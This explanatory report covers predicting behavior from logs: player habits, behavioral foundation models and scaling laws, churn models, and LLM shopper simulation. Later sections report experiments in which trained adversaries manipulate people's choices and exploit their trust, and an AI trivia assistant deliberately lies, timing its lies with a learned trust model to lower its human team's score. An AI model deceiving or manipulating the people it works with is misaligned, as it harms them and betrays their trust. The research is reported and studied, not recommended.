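The score therefore depends only on how often a player uses her favorite style. Someone who divides her matches equally between two styles gets 0.55. Someone who uses one style half the time and spreads the rest across the other 20 gets the same score, though she is arguably more flexible.

As expected, flexible players won slightly less often in *League* and more often in *Teamfight Tactics*, but people tended to keep their habits in both games. Flexibility in *Teamfight Tactics* was the second most useful of the model's many inputs for predicting flexibility in *League*. Flexibility in *League* ranked fourth for predicting flexibility in *Teamfight Tactics*, behind measures such as the number of matches a person played each day. Both were more useful than the player's win rate in the game concerned. Elite players adapted somewhat more to what each game rewarded,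 but they kept part of their usual style.

This is decent evidence that play reflects something lasting about the player, though how much is less clear. The best models explained 22 percent of the variation in flexibility in *League* and 46 percent in *Teamfight Tactics*. Their typical errors were about 12 percent and 26 percent smaller than those from guessing the average for everyone. Both models also used win rates, skill and detailed records of how much people played, so the percentages overstate how well flexibility in one game predicts flexibility in the other.

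The pressure to change was also weak, at least in *League*. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, moving from one end of the flexibility scale to the other was associated with a win rate less than one percentage point lower in *League* and about 3.5 points higher in *Teamfight Tactics*. A player could easily keep an inefficient habit because its effect on winning was too small to notice. The two games also share a publisher, many characters and a competitive ranking system. These data cannot show whether the same habit appears when someone chooses a restaurant or a career.

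### What hours of play do not show

Playtime is easy to record but hard to interpret, because an extra hour might mean that someone is having fun with friends or avoiding a problem at home. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) obtained publishers' records for 38,935 players of seven games and surveyed the players over six weeks. They found little or no evidence that playing more made people feel better or worse. They estimated that the average player would have to play 10 more hours a day than usual to notice a difference.

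Records from a single game miss the time people spend on others. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being in casual adult Nintendo players* (Ballou et al., 2025) covers more of that time, using records from 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo Switch games. Time spent playing was unrelated to well-being over periods ranging from hours to a year. Well-being was, however, related to how well people thought gaming fitted into their lives, though people who are already happy may judge their hobbies more kindly.

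The average can be near zero even if gaming helps some people and harms others. The logs alone would not separate these groups, because both might play the same number of hours. Records of individual actions can add some information. In a study described by Luo and colleagues, 20 people played *The Division 2*, a shooter, and rated their engagement throughout. A model that used gameplay video and controller input distinguished high engagement from low 64.5 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 72 percent when the model also accounted for which 20-minute part of the session each moment came from. The researchers had discarded moments when engagement was close to the player's average, so both figures probably overstate the model's accuracy.

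Researchers can learn how players feel more directly by asking them. Vuorre and colleagues (2024) worked with the developer of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning, to put short questions about mood into the game. Among 8,695 players, the average mood during play was 0.034 points higher than at the start of a session, on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the improvement came in the first 15 minutes. The true average may be lower, because people who weren't enjoying themselves could stop playing before the next question appeared. But with the answers, the researchers could connect particular moments of play with how people felt, which they could not have done from play logs alone.

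## How far more data and larger models improve prediction

Language models became much more capable as developers trained larger ones on more text, and several companies are now trying the same approach with behavioral logs. Larger models and more data have generally produced better predictions of what a user does next. But the improvement over a good conventional model is often modest, and most tests cover only short-term behavior within the product that supplied the data.

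### How a behavioral foundation model works

Most of these models have two parts. An embedder turns each event into a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes the vectors in order and predicts the next event.

An event contains more information than a word does. Mira's first purchase has a name, a price and a time, and perhaps a description and a picture. The embedder combines these into one vector, so a new $3.99 pack can get a vector close to that of the $2.99 starter pack before many people have bought it. The transformer then weights each earlier event by its relevance to the prediction. To predict what Mira does after joining a guild, it might give her purchase a large weight and her opening the game a small one.

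The transformer's output is also a vector. To score a possible next event, the model multiplies this vector by the event's own vector, number by number, and adds up the results. Suppose the output is (2, 1) and only three events can follow (all the numbers are invented):

| Possible next event | Vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a guild message | (1, 0) | 2 | 67% |
| Buy gems | (0, 1) | 1 | 24% |
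| Close the game | (1, −2) | 0 | 9% |

To get the probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. During training, a program adjusts both parts of the model to raise the probability of the event that came next.

Developers can then reuse the model. To recommend products, they rank them by the model's scores. To predict churn or purchases, they feed the vector that summarizes a user's history into a smaller model, which they train on past users whose outcomes they know. They train the large model only once, and each new task may need relatively few examples.

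### Three models of players

In *player2vec*, Wang, Honari-Jahromi and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the mobile game company King, applied a version of this method to games. They used 15 days of logs from 10,000 players, about 125,000 sessions. Their model filled gaps in the log using the events before and after, rather than predicting the next event. A version with 2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) filled 70 percent of the gaps correctly. Versions with 20 million and 121 million parameters got 93 and 96 percent right.

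Size alone may not explain the improvement, because the larger versions also processed two to four times as much play at once. Filling gaps is also easier than forecasting. If a log shows that a player started level 12 and later level 13, the missing event between them is probably the end of level 12. The study did not test whether the models could predict churn or purchases, and it did not compare them with a conventional model.

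Gou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more practical outcomes at Tencent in *Large-scale User Game Lifecycle Representation Learning*. They pretrained a model to fill in hidden actions in the records of 6 million users, then used it to summarize each of 600 million users in 256 numbers. The records covered about 300 games and more than 50 types of action, including searches and ad clicks as well as play. Popular games dominated the data, so the researchers hid actions from less popular games more often to make the model learn about those too. They also marked periods of inactivity longer than seven days so that the model could learn from them.

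The team added these summaries to five advertising models that already used more than 600 facts about users and games. The models predicted who would register for a game after seeing an ad for it. Given one person who registered and one who did not, the models ranked the person who registered higher about 85.8 percent of the time on average without the summaries and 87.5 percent with them. For purchases inside one popular game, the same measure rose from 93.5 to 94.1 percent.

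In a week-long A/B test in February 2023, the summaries raised registrations from ads by about 22 percent and revenue per user in the game's shop by 0.82 percent. A small improvement in ranking may have raised registrations a lot because advertisers show ads mainly to people near the top of the list. But no group went without ads, so the test does not show how many of the extra registrants would have found the game anyway. The shop result is probably a better guide to what a studio could gain among its existing players, since the shop's model already used detailed records of their play.

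Even the smaller gain could be worth the pretraining, which took 200 hours on four graphics processors. For a game that earns $100 million a year, 0.82 percent more revenue is $820,000.

*BehaviorFormer* (Schneider, Fahrner and colleagues, 2026) had a different goal, which was to identify distinct activities in play. The researchers trained a transformer on a single six-hour *Minecraft* session with 26 players, first to predict the next event or movement and then to sort half-minute stretches of play into distinct groups. It found 23 recognizable activities, such as tunneling, farming and traveling by boat. The sorting gave a clearer description of play but did not improve prediction, as the error was 1 percent higher than that of the same transformer without it. The researchers tested the model on other moments from the same players and session, which gives little evidence of how it would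 handle new players.

### Phone logs and feeds

*BehaveGPT*, by Gong, Ding and colleagues (2025), used much more data, from phones made by the Chinese company Honor. The main test covered 81,102 users over three months. The model had to predict which of 39 kinds of behavior, such as reading news or working, would come next. It was right 47 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the best of ten alternatives.

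The team also tested whether starting from a language model helped, training models on up to 600 million records. It helped with about 50 million records, but with 600 million, a model trained only on behavior did better. General knowledge from text seems to make up for a shortage of logs but become less useful as the logs accumulate.

Researchers at Meta developed two of the ten alternatives, HSTU and Wukong, for large recommendation systems. HSTU treats a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and its developers have built versions with more than a trillion parameters. Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) notes in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* that both designs have improved with size. He adds that Netflix reported steady improvement from enlarging its model but published no formula for the improvement.

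On the Honor logs, however, HSTU was right only 25 percent of the time. The BehaveGPT team may have tuned HSTU less carefully than its own model. Still, the result suggests that a model good at choosing among millions of videos may not be good at predicting what someone does next on a phone.

### The Unbox AI scaling study

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Brüel Gabrielsson's study reports about 600 training runs on records of retail searches, views, clicks and purchases. He works at Unbox AI, which builds behavioral foundation models and so benefits if people believe such models scale well.

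One question was how to spend a fixed amount of computing power. Training takes roughly C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of events. A larger model therefore has to train on fewer events. The best choices followed these patterns:

N ∝ C^0.617 and D ∝ C^0.383

With ten times as much computing power, a developer should make the model about 4.1 times larger and train it on about 2.4 times as many events. The best number of events per parameter therefore falls as computing power grows.

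| Operations | Best number of parameters | Training events | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.7 million | 240 million | 344 |
| 10^16 | 2.5 million | 664 million | 265 |
| 10^17 | 8.7 million | 1.9 billion | 222 |
| 10^18 | 39 million | 4.3 billion | 110 |
| 10^19 | 216 million | 7.7 billion | 36 |

A common rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens of text per parameter. Small behavioral models needed far more data per parameter than that, but the largest came close to it. The ratios for behavioral models come from smooth curves fitted to the runs. The figure of 36 events per parameter is approximate, since the best single run at the largest budget used only 15.

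The data requirement in the last row is large but achievable. If each user produces 100 events a day, an app with about 210,000 daily users would record 7.7 billion events in a year. The logs of many mid-sized apps could therefore provide enough data to train a model of this size.

The formula may not hold for other kinds of data. Gong and colleagues fitted a different one to their phone logs:

prediction error = a/N^0.51 + b/D^0.23 + a constant

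If training compute is again proportional to N × D, the best model size grows only as C^0.31, because 0.23/(0.51 + 0.23) is about 0.31. The number of events per parameter should then rise with computing power, the opposite of what Brüel Gabrielsson found. Gong and colleagues also estimated the best ratio at only about 5 events per parameter. Their models had at most 24 million parameters, and they tested ratios from 1 to 10, so the two studies cover quite different ranges. Until someone fits both kinds of data over the same range, a developer would be unwise to apply either formula to a new product.

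### Why a better training score can mean worse rankings

Training reduces a model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the event that came next. A shop cares more about ranking, meaning whether the right product appears near the top of a list. Brüel Gabrielsson found that these two measures can give conflicting results.

The retail data contained around 100 million possible actions, far too many to score at every step of training. The program instead compares the true next event with a sample of wrong answers. At first it takes these from other customers' next events, so popular products appear as wrong answers very often. The model learns to mark them down. A model that minimizes this loss gives each event a score in proportion to:

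(probability that the event comes next for this user) ÷ (how often the event appears in the sample)

Suppose Mira has a 20 percent chance of choosing a popular quest next and a 2 percent chance of choosing an obscure one. If the popular quest makes up 10 percent of the sample and the obscure one 0.1 percent, their scores are 0.20/0.10 = 2 and 0.02/0.001 = 20. The model ranks the obscure quest first, although Mira is ten times as likely to choose the popular one.

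A later stage of training reduces this distortion by adding up to 2 million wrong answers drawn evenly from the whole catalogue. The best number depends on whether the goal is low loss or good ranking. In one set of runs, loss was lowest with about 1 million extra wrong answers, but the ranking was best with 65,000. In the runs with the least compute, settings with lower loss usually gave worse rankings, but by 10^18 operations they always gave better ones.

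When the study varied model size instead, loss and ranking agreed closely at every budget. The disagreement therefore matters mainly for tuning these models and isn't a reason to avoid making them larger. A company that compares versions only by training loss could still choose the wrong one.

### Why the study shows neither a ceiling nor general foresight

In the best runs, the model's top ten guesses included the true next event 45 percent of the time at the smallest budget and 67 percent at the largest. The model chose from a pool of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 items, not the full catalogue, and the pools differed between budgets. The scores are therefore only a rough guide to progress, but they show no sign that progress had stopped.

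Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 30,000 times the study's largest compute budget. Each behavioral model was trained on sequences of only 256 events, so the study cannot show what a much longer history would add. But continued improvement doesn't show that prediction can become perfect, because a larger model cannot remove irreducible error.

The study also does not show that these models can predict people's behavior in general. Much of a retail log is easy to predict. For example, someone who searches for running shoes will probably look at running shoes next. The study did not test forecasts a year ahead or whether showing a customer something else would change what they bought.

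### Simple models and churn

Simpler methods are strong competitors to large models for predicting churn, meaning which customers will leave. A review cited in *e-Profits* (2025) found that combinations of decision trees were consistently among the most accurate methods. XGBoost, a popular example, builds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It works on counts such as days since the last visit, needs no pretraining, and often runs on an ordinary computer.

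Hand-picked measures can also predict a lot in games. Luo and colleagues describe a study of more than 75,000 battle-royale matches, in which such measures predicted players' final ranks better than three standard rating systems did.

The best test of a behavioral foundation model would compare it with a well-tuned set of decision trees at predicting which players will leave, using the same game logs. None of the three game studies above did this. Tencent's comparison is the closest because it tested whether the summaries improved models that already used hundreds of hand-picked measures, but those models predicted registrations and purchases rather than departures. Decision trees slightly beat a model based on life2vec in the Dutch contest on predicting births.

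Simple models have limits too. *CognitionNet* (2025) studied keen players of an online skill game played for cash. Some kept playing as much as before, some cut back, and others left for good. A random forest, another combination of decision trees, had trouble sorting players into these three groups with more than 60 percent accuracy, and most of its success came from identifying those who left. It relied mainly on the time since a player's last game, the size of their stakes and their net winnings, and made little use of how they played their hands.

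A model trained on full sequences might detect a change in how someone plays before they cut back, unless the cause lies outside the game and has not yet affected their play.

### Language models and the next action of a shopper

Online shopping offers a better test of what logs add to a language model's general knowledge. *OPeRA* (2025) is a public dataset of real shopping sessions. A model has to predict a shopper's next action from their profile, earlier actions, stated reasons and the contents of the pages they saw. The options are varied, and even the most common type of click, on reviews, makes up only 21 percent of clicks. Purchases make up 6 percent.

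The scoring can be strict. *Customer-R1* (2025) counts a prediction as correct only if every part matches the real action. If a shopper searches for "women's running shoes" and the model predicts "running shoes", it gets no credit.

*Shop-R1* (2025) compared three approaches on the OPeRA data. A language model given instructions but not trained on shoppers' behavior predicted it poorly. Training the model on examples of that behavior improved its predictions substantially, and adding reinforcement learning improved them further, especially on the strict test. The data provided only 8,212 training examples, from fewer than 700 sessions. The model therefore learned something from real behavior that it had not learned from text, and a company may not need a huge number of logs to benefit.

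Another approach puts a person's history in the prompt without training the model on it. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that also has live streams and a shop. Models had to predict actions such as likes, shares and purchases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100 overall.

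A longer history did not necessarily improve predictions once the prompt exceeded about 32,000 tokens, although older events probably matter. When the team traced 180 purchases and similar actions back through the logs, more than 60 percent seemed to depend on something the person had done more than three days earlier. A language model proposed these links and people checked them, so they are plausible but not proven to be causal. Still, they suggest the models missed useful information in the longer histories.

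The models also consistently overestimated how often people would act, made different users look alike, and imitated dissatisfied customers poorly. These errors matter especially for churn, because a model that predicts everyone will keep watching and buying will miss those who are losing interest. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Predicting every action exactly may be the wrong target, since a shop that wants to know whether a customer will buy shoes today has little use for her next scroll. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* that people make meaningless movements, such as scrolling too far and immediately scrolling back. They trained a model on 5,274 real sessions from the online retailer Alibaba and rewarded it for whole sessions. The reward was high if the model clicked and bought about as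 often as the real shopper and chose similar kinds of products.

### Why a model of one game rarely fits another

A language model can learn from millions of websites because they share the same words, but games don't share event names. One studio may log guildJoined and another clan_enter, and a model that treats names as arbitrary symbols cannot identify them as equivalent. The same name can also mean different things, since completing a level might take 30 seconds in a puzzle game and three hours in an adventure game.

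The problem can occur even within one game. In the *Minecraft* study, each kind of tree had its own token, and different trees grew in different regions. The model therefore grouped cutting down spruce separately from cutting down oak or birch, although a player would probably consider them the same activity.

Tencent's model uses actions that most games share, such as logging in and paying. This makes the model easier to apply across games, but leaves out much of what is distinctive about how someone plays. Wang and colleagues translated King's internal codes into words, and Unbox AI's embedder uses text descriptions of products. Both methods can help a model recognize similar events under different names if the descriptions are good.

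BehaveGPT took a transformer trained on phone logs and adapted it to records of people's movements. It kept the middle layers, which can learn general patterns of order and timing, and replaced some of the parts tied to particular event names. The adapted model correctly predicted the purpose of a person's next trip 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in a test without the phone data.

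Training on a different kind of log did improve prediction, but phone use and travel both follow the daily cycle of work, meals and sleep. A puzzle game and a shooter may have much less in common. If each studio has to retrain most of its model, the advantage stays with companies that run many games or already have millions of players.

### Training agents on recorded play

Some companies also use recorded play to train agents that can act. Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (WHAM), introduced as Muse in 2025, was trained on the equivalent of several years of continuous play of *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. It predicts both the next image on the screen and the next controller input, so designers can use it to generate plausible continuations of a scene. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent trained on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. Software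 inferred from the videos which controls the players had used. In games it had not seen, the agent's success rate was up to 52 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch.

General Intuition has attracted the most money. In September 2026 it raised $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*). Its data come from a sister company, Medal, whose software lets people save and share clips of their games. Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and expects uploads to reach 3 billion clips a year (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026, *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips*). The company had earlier rejected OpenAI's $500 million offer for the video data (Dina, 2026, *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*).

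Many of the clips come with a record of which button the player pressed and when. Pim de Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, considers these action labels more valuable than the footage, according to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*. A video of a car turning does not show whether the driver steered or the car skidded. The labels let a model separate the player's actions from the game's response.

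De Witte also argues that the clips are rich in rare events, such as crashes, that a robot or a self-driving car might need to handle. But people save clips of moments they want to show others, so the collection probably overrepresents spectacular wins and accidents and includes too few of the dull sessions after which people stop playing. That could help train a robot but seriously weaken predictions of churn. The company's valuation reflects investors' hopes for such agents and is not evidence that the company can forecast what its players will do.

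These models mostly learn how people in general act in a given situation. Suppose half of all players always go left at a fork and half always go right. A model without information about the player should give each direction a 50 percent chance, which is accurate for the population but doesn't help predict any one player's choice. If the model also has a record of which way the player went last time, it can predict the next choice perfectly. Real habits are seldom so regular, and in chess, using a player's own games improved move predictions only slightly.

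An agent can be good at a game without being able to predict how a particular person plays it. It could win by making moves that no human would make, or by combining the habits of thousands of players. Its developers would have to test it on the person's later sessions to show that it had learned how that person plays. General Intuition could try this if it can link clips to the accounts that uploaded them. But Medal describes the goal as agents that can make decisions within worlds, for uses such as finding bugs, and one player's habits matter little for that.

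## Training systems to steer people with learned models of behavior

A model trained on recorded behavior can stand in for people while another system learns to influence them. The second system can try thousands of tactics on the simulated user before it is used on real people. In small experiments, strategies learned this way changed what new people did, sometimes by a lot. But the tasks were short and artificial, and in the best-studied one, a simple rule written by hand did as well as the trained system.

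### Practicing on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) give the clearest demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network on people's recorded choices in a task. The network processed each person's choices and rewards in order, kept a running summary of them and predicted the next choice. The researchers then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second system, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled what the simulated person experienced, such as when a choice paid off, and received a reward each time the simulated person behaved as the researchers intended. They used a simulation because training the adversary directly on people would have been too slow and required too many participants.

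Finally, the researchers tried the adversary on new people. The network now followed each person's choices instead of making its own, and updated its summary, which the adversary used to pick its next move.

One of their tasks came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether people could be influenced more efficiently with mathematical models of choice than with psychological rules of thumb. A participant chooses 100 times between two squares on a screen and learns after each choice whether it earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary secretly sets whether each square will pay. Its goal is to make the participant choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

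The adversary has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply pay people for choosing the target. Anyone who picked the same square all 100 times would earn 25 cents, whichever square it was.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on records from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These 157 people chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards. Simulated people had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time, so the effect on real people was about three quarters as large as the simulated effect (20 versus 26.4 percentage points). The researchers suggest that the two groups of people may have differed.

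The adversary succeeded mainly by placing the other square's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Suppose a person is 90 percent likely to choose the target at some moments and 50 percent likely at others. If all 25 of the other square's rewards come at the 90 percent moments, she will find only two or three of them, compared with 12 or 13 if they come at the 50 percent moments.

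In simulations, the adversary often began by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it less often, which saved rewards for later, and placed the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it. If the person switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often again. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square once and finding nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after they left it.

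These tactics depended on how people actually behave. The researchers also trained an adversary against simulated people who followed Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their recommender, and it got them to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time. Against the network trained on human records, the same adversary succeeded 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the adversary trained against that network. The human records therefore contained information useful for steering choices that Q-learning does not capture, at least in simulation.

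### A hand-written rule that did as well

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the competition's winning entry, which used no machine learning. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth as the session went on. If a participant chose the other option, the pattern paused until they chose the target again. Across 262 people, this rule produced a 69.8 percent preference for the target.

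According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the rule's designers, the idea came from watching colleagues try their earlier schedules and repeatedly say they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy predicting a pattern and would stay with an option that offered one. They had also entered fixed schedules, which set every reward in advance regardless of what the participant did. The best of these reached about 64 percent.

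| Method | Responds to the person's choices | Learned from recorded behavior | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | No | No | about 64% |
| Hand-written rule | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| Trained adversary | Yes | Yes | 70% |

The trained adversary's result comes from a separate experiment, so small differences in the table mean little. But a schedule that was the same for everyone produced about 14 of the 20 points, and responding to each person's choices added about 6. There is no sign that learning from 484 people's records achieved more than a clever designer could, which supports the view that design matters more than data.

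A different advantage of the trained system is that nobody had to think of the tactic. The same procedure can search for one in any task with suitable records. The system was also very simple by current standards. Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that the network that imitated people in this task had only 10 cells, the units that store its running summary. A larger model trained on millions of players might find tactics that a designer would miss, but this experiment can't show that.

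### Causing mistakes and building trust

Another experiment tested whether an adversary could cause people to make mistakes. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared in 90 percent of 350 trials, and do nothing when they saw another. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not how often each appeared. It received no information about the participant.

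Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitating network on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They then tested the adversary's ordering on 139 new people, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in random order. The adversary had put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but not all of them, since a cluster would have put people on alert. It produced this small increase, about two errors in 350 trials, using only knowledge of how people behave on average.

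In the trust task, a participant received 20 units of money in each of 10 rounds and could invest any part of it with a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner then chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained the imitating network on 232 people whose partner had instead paid back random amounts. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

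The profit-seeking adversary started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. Among 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random partner or the fair adversary.

The fair adversary also had to win people's trust, because it couldn't equalize earnings if they invested too little. If someone invests 10 of her 20 units, the partner receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. But if she invests only 4, she keeps 16 and the partner receives 12, so the partner ends up with less even if it returns nothing. The adversary therefore repaid a lot early on to encourage larger investments, then adjusted later repayments to even out the totals. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the random or the profit-seeking partner did.

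Both adversaries used the same model of people and the same training method, and differed only in the score used to train them. A company's choice of goal would matter in the same way, and a score based on engagement can favor changing users rather than serving them.

### Influencing a partner in *Overcooked*

In the choice task, the adversary could try any schedule on the simulated person. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes an agent trained without a simulator, using only recordings of people playing together. The method, offline reinforcement learning, trains a policy on a fixed set of past records.

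The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players put ingredients in a pot, wait for soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The researchers recorded 20 long games under the normal rules. They recorded five more in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. They then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, and in another, it counted double if it contained only tomatoes. The agent had to get its partner to help with a goal that the people in the recordings had not been pursuing.

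The agent could learn to steer its partner by combining parts of different recorded games. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player sees a plate nearby, takes it and delivers a soup. The method gives each situation a value based on the rewards that tend to follow. If a delivery is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, a plate on the counter beside the partner, two steps before delivery, is worth 8.1 points. Putting the plate there, one step earlier, is worth about 7.3. The agent can therefore learn to leave a plate for its partner, even though no player in the recordings did so to get a soup delivered.

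The researchers saw this tactic in the trials with people. The agent put a plate near its partner and went to fetch more ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup. The researchers checked that this sequence did not occur in the training data, although its parts did.

In the trials, ten people played 30 short games with each agent in each kitchen. The agent trained by offline reinforcement learning earned more on average than agents that copied the recorded players, copied only the best games, or had learned by playing with other software. Its advantage over the copying agents was larger under the new scoring than under the normal rules.

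A better score could simply mean that the agent cooked well. As evidence of influence, Hong and colleagues point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weak evidence by itself, because no soup is ready when a game begins.

Their other experiment better tested whether the agent succeeded by influencing people. They trained a new agent on games in which one player knew that tomato soups counted double and the other knew only that some information was missing. The agent also estimated its partner's goal from the last few moments of play. It learned to block the way to the onions when the partner seemed to be heading for them, and to go back to its own work when the partner turned toward the tomatoes. With real people, it scored higher than all the alternatives, including one that received the same recent history but was not separately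 trained to model the partner. The researchers then paired every agent with a program that always picked up onions and could not be influenced. The agents performed about equally well with this program, so the new agent's advantage with people probably came from changing their behavior.

This result is stronger evidence for the value of personal data than the choice task is, because the agent did better when it tracked its partner's behavior. But the agent needed only a few seconds of behavior from the current game, and no record of the partner's past.

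### An AI teammate that learned when to lie

A newer experiment used a learned model of trust to harm real teams. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers and talking, each student divided points among the three teammates and the AI. The team earned the points given to whoever was right, so it did best when its members knew whom to trust.

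For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. A model predicted how the students would divide their points after each possible sequence of right and wrong answers, and the assistant used these predictions to plan when to lie. It had to tell the truth often enough to keep some influence. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the teammate who had been most accurate so far.

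The researchers tested two models of trust. With 13 teams, the assistant used a neural network trained on human data, and scores fell significantly below their earlier level. With the other 12, it used a simpler formula from psychology. Scores fell less, and the drop could have been due to chance. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant, which suggests that the learned model helped the assistant lower scores, but the versions also differed in their scoring rules and in how they planned ahead. The experiment did not include an assistant that lied equally often at random times, so the harm from good timing can't be separated from the harm from wrong answers.

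As the AI's errors accumulated, the students noticed and gave its answers fewer points, but not quickly enough to prevent the damage. Musaffar and colleagues say their model depends on immediate, clear feedback about who was right, which a trivia game provides but most work does not. They think these limits make the attack largely ineffective in the real world.

### Centaur, a general model of human choices

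Each of these experiments needed its own model of how people behave in one task. A company could work much faster with a simulated user that responded realistically to almost anything. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to build one. It is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

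The researchers then tested Centaur on people from the same experiments whom they had left out of the training. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made (a geometric mean, calculated from the reported loss), compared with about 57 percent for specialized psychological models and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. It predicted choices better than the specialized models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did so when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a choice between two.

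Critics have focused on how Centaur behaves when it runs by itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from everything she has done so far and generating a whole series of choices without input from her.

A model can predict a player's next choice accurately and still fail to play like that player. Suppose option A usually gives a reward for the first 50 turns of a game and option B usually does for the next 50. A player chooses A until turn 55, notices the change and chooses B from then on. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice gets 98 of the last 99 turns right and misses only the switch. If the same model plays by itself, starting with A, it never switches to B.

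In a task like this, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more realistically when it played alone. In a second task, people explore more when they have several turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. On a card-sorting test absent from its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

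Binz and colleagues had also reported success on the second task. They had compared Centaur with people on total rewards and on an estimate of how much each explored, while the critics looked at how Centaur's choices changed with the number of turns left. A simulated user can therefore match people on one measure and fail to match them on another in the same task.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur a memory test on which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated as many as 256. A policy trained on such a simulated user might learn to rely on users remembering more than real people can.

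Other papers are more favorable. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to tell from human behavior, but recommends continually checking simulators against new human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from 50 experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants, 25 at a time. The study then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people and concluded that they can generalize to humans. An imperfect simulator can therefore be a good source of ideas, provided someone tests them on people afterward.

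Small errors in a simulated user matter most when training a steering policy, because the simulated user produces every choice and the errors can add up over a long session. Once the policy interacts with a real person, it observes each of her choices and can correct its model of her.

### Simulated individuals

Centaur represents people in general, but other researchers have tried to simulate particular people with language models. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans, then prompted it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. Its answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only about 81 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the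 study's main result, that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

That figure can overstate how personal the simulations are, because a model can get many answers right by always giving the most common one. Park and colleagues partly addressed this by testing simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and race. Those scored about 71 percent on the same scale, so the interviews added roughly 14 points.

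*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, used a stricter measure to test "digital twins", simulations of people who had already answered hundreds of questions. The people and their twins completed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2. By the formula used earlier for personality, a twin with that correlation would put someone on the correct side of the average about 56 percent of the time. The twins also varied less than the people did, much as the language models tested on Kuaishou's records made different users look alike. The detailed personal data helped capture differences between people but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers.

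These errors may not matter much to a company choosing one offer for everybody, which needs only the average response, but they matter a great deal to a company that wants to test 500 offers on a model of Mira and show her the one that does best.

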